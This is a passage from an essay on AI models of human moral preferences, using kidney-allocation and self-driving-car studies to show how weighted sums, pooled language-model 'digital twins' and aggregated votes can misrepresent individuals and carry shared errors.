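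Some people may have had no settled view. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studies people who can't decide which patient should get a kidney, and points out that earlier research on such choices had concentrated on strict preferences. A survey that makes everyone pick a patient records an incomplete preference as an answer, which a voting rule then counts like any other. If the person would be equally content with either patient, this does her little harm, but it may greatly harm one of the patients.

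### What a weighted sum leaves out

Interviews can reveal reasons that people's choices alone don't show. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 members of the public explained aloud how they would allocate kidneys. Half used thresholds or weighed a feature differently at different levels. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six lacked confidence in their decisions, with some saying that more information about a patient could change their minds.

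A threshold can make a weighted sum fail badly outside the cases it learned from. Suppose a woman counts each year of life gained as 1 point up to ten years, ignores years beyond that, and counts each dependent child as 4 points. If her sample cases never involve more than ten years, a weighted sum will fit them perfectly. Then suppose one patient has no children and would gain 25 years, while another has two children and would gain ten. The model ranks the first patient higher, 25 to 18, but she would choose the second because she counts only ten of the first patient's 25 years.

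A more flexible model could learn the threshold, but only from cases that cross it. Many of the interviewees also simplified hard cases by ignoring some features or counting each patient's advantages. A model that predicts their choices may still misrepresent the reasons for them, and its predictions in a new kind of case depend on how it represents those reasons. Thirteen of the 20 interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

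### Language models as digital twins

A language model could in principle take account of reasons as well as choices. A digital twin is a model meant to answer as one particular person would. One example comes from the study Earp and colleagues cited, in which a language model used interviews to predict people's attitudes. The study's 85% figure already allows for people's inconsistency, because the model matched their survey answers 85% as accurately as they did themselves when they repeated the survey two weeks later.

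In a less encouraging test from the kidney research, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 on half of all the participants' answers, pooled together, and tested it on the rest. It made more errors than small neural networks trained separately on each person, for both steady and unsteady participants. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, and the two methods differed both in the type of model and in whose answers it learned from. The researchers attribute GPT-2's additional errors to the pooling.

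Pooling matters because a model can describe a group well and its members badly. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' controversial cases, 53% of the answers favoured one patient and 47% the other, while individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Three imaginary twins of this group would perform very differently:

| Method of prediction | Right about individuals | Predicted split |
|---|---|---|
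| Give everyone the more popular answer | 53% | 100 to 0 |
| Assign answers at random in the group's proportions | 50% | 53 to 47 |
| Give each person their own usual answer | 86% | Close to 53 to 47 |

The random method reproduces the group's split exactly but uses no information about any individual. That might be enough to forecast a simple vote between two options, but it would be useless for deciding which islander wants to emigrate or for bargaining on someone's behalf. Matching a population's average answers therefore doesn't show that any twin in a set can represent a person.

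GPT-2 wasn't tested on unfamiliar questions. Its new cases combined the same eight patient features as its training cases in new ways, with values from the same ranges. A new medical treatment or a sudden shortage of organs could make other considerations matter. The Moral Machine models and the food charity's models were also tested only on new combinations of familiar features. The kidney and car dilemmas involved life and death, but the choices were hypothetical, and earlier experiments found that hypothetical choices were at best a modest guide to real ones. None of these projects tested its models against people's choices in real, rare, high-stakes decisions.

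### Which errors cancel

Noothigattu and colleagues believe that much of the noise in hasty or ill-informed answers cancels out when a system combines many people. For random lapses that is plausible. If 60% of a large group usually favour one patient, and everyone gives the opposite answer 14% of the time, that patient can expect

0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 ≈ 57%

of the votes. The majority shrinks but survives. The pantry lost its majority because the errors fell mainly on one side.

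Kahng and colleagues' guarantee for the Borda count also requires the errors in different voters' models to be independent, but models of the same form, built from the same survey, will share some mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people all ignore gains beyond ten years, as the woman with the threshold does, and their models are weighted sums fitted only to cases with gains of ten years or less. For a patient who would gain 40 years, every model overstates the value by 30 points. Averaging doesn't reduce that error, just as it didn't with the panels of AI judges.

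The surveys could create shared errors in other ways. The Moral Machine's dilemmas leave out the probability and degree of harm, so none of the 1.3 million models accounts for them. If tired participants in the kidney studies tended to rely on a single feature, their models would all give that feature too much weight. Adding voters would not correct either error, but it might help to ask some of them about cases that include the missing features, or to question them again when they are rested.

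A charity or a transplant committee can also use the models only for routine cases and ask living people when a case looks strange, but a self-driving car can't. Noothigattu and colleagues would let the car's models vote only in emergencies, when every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and the law had not settled what to do.
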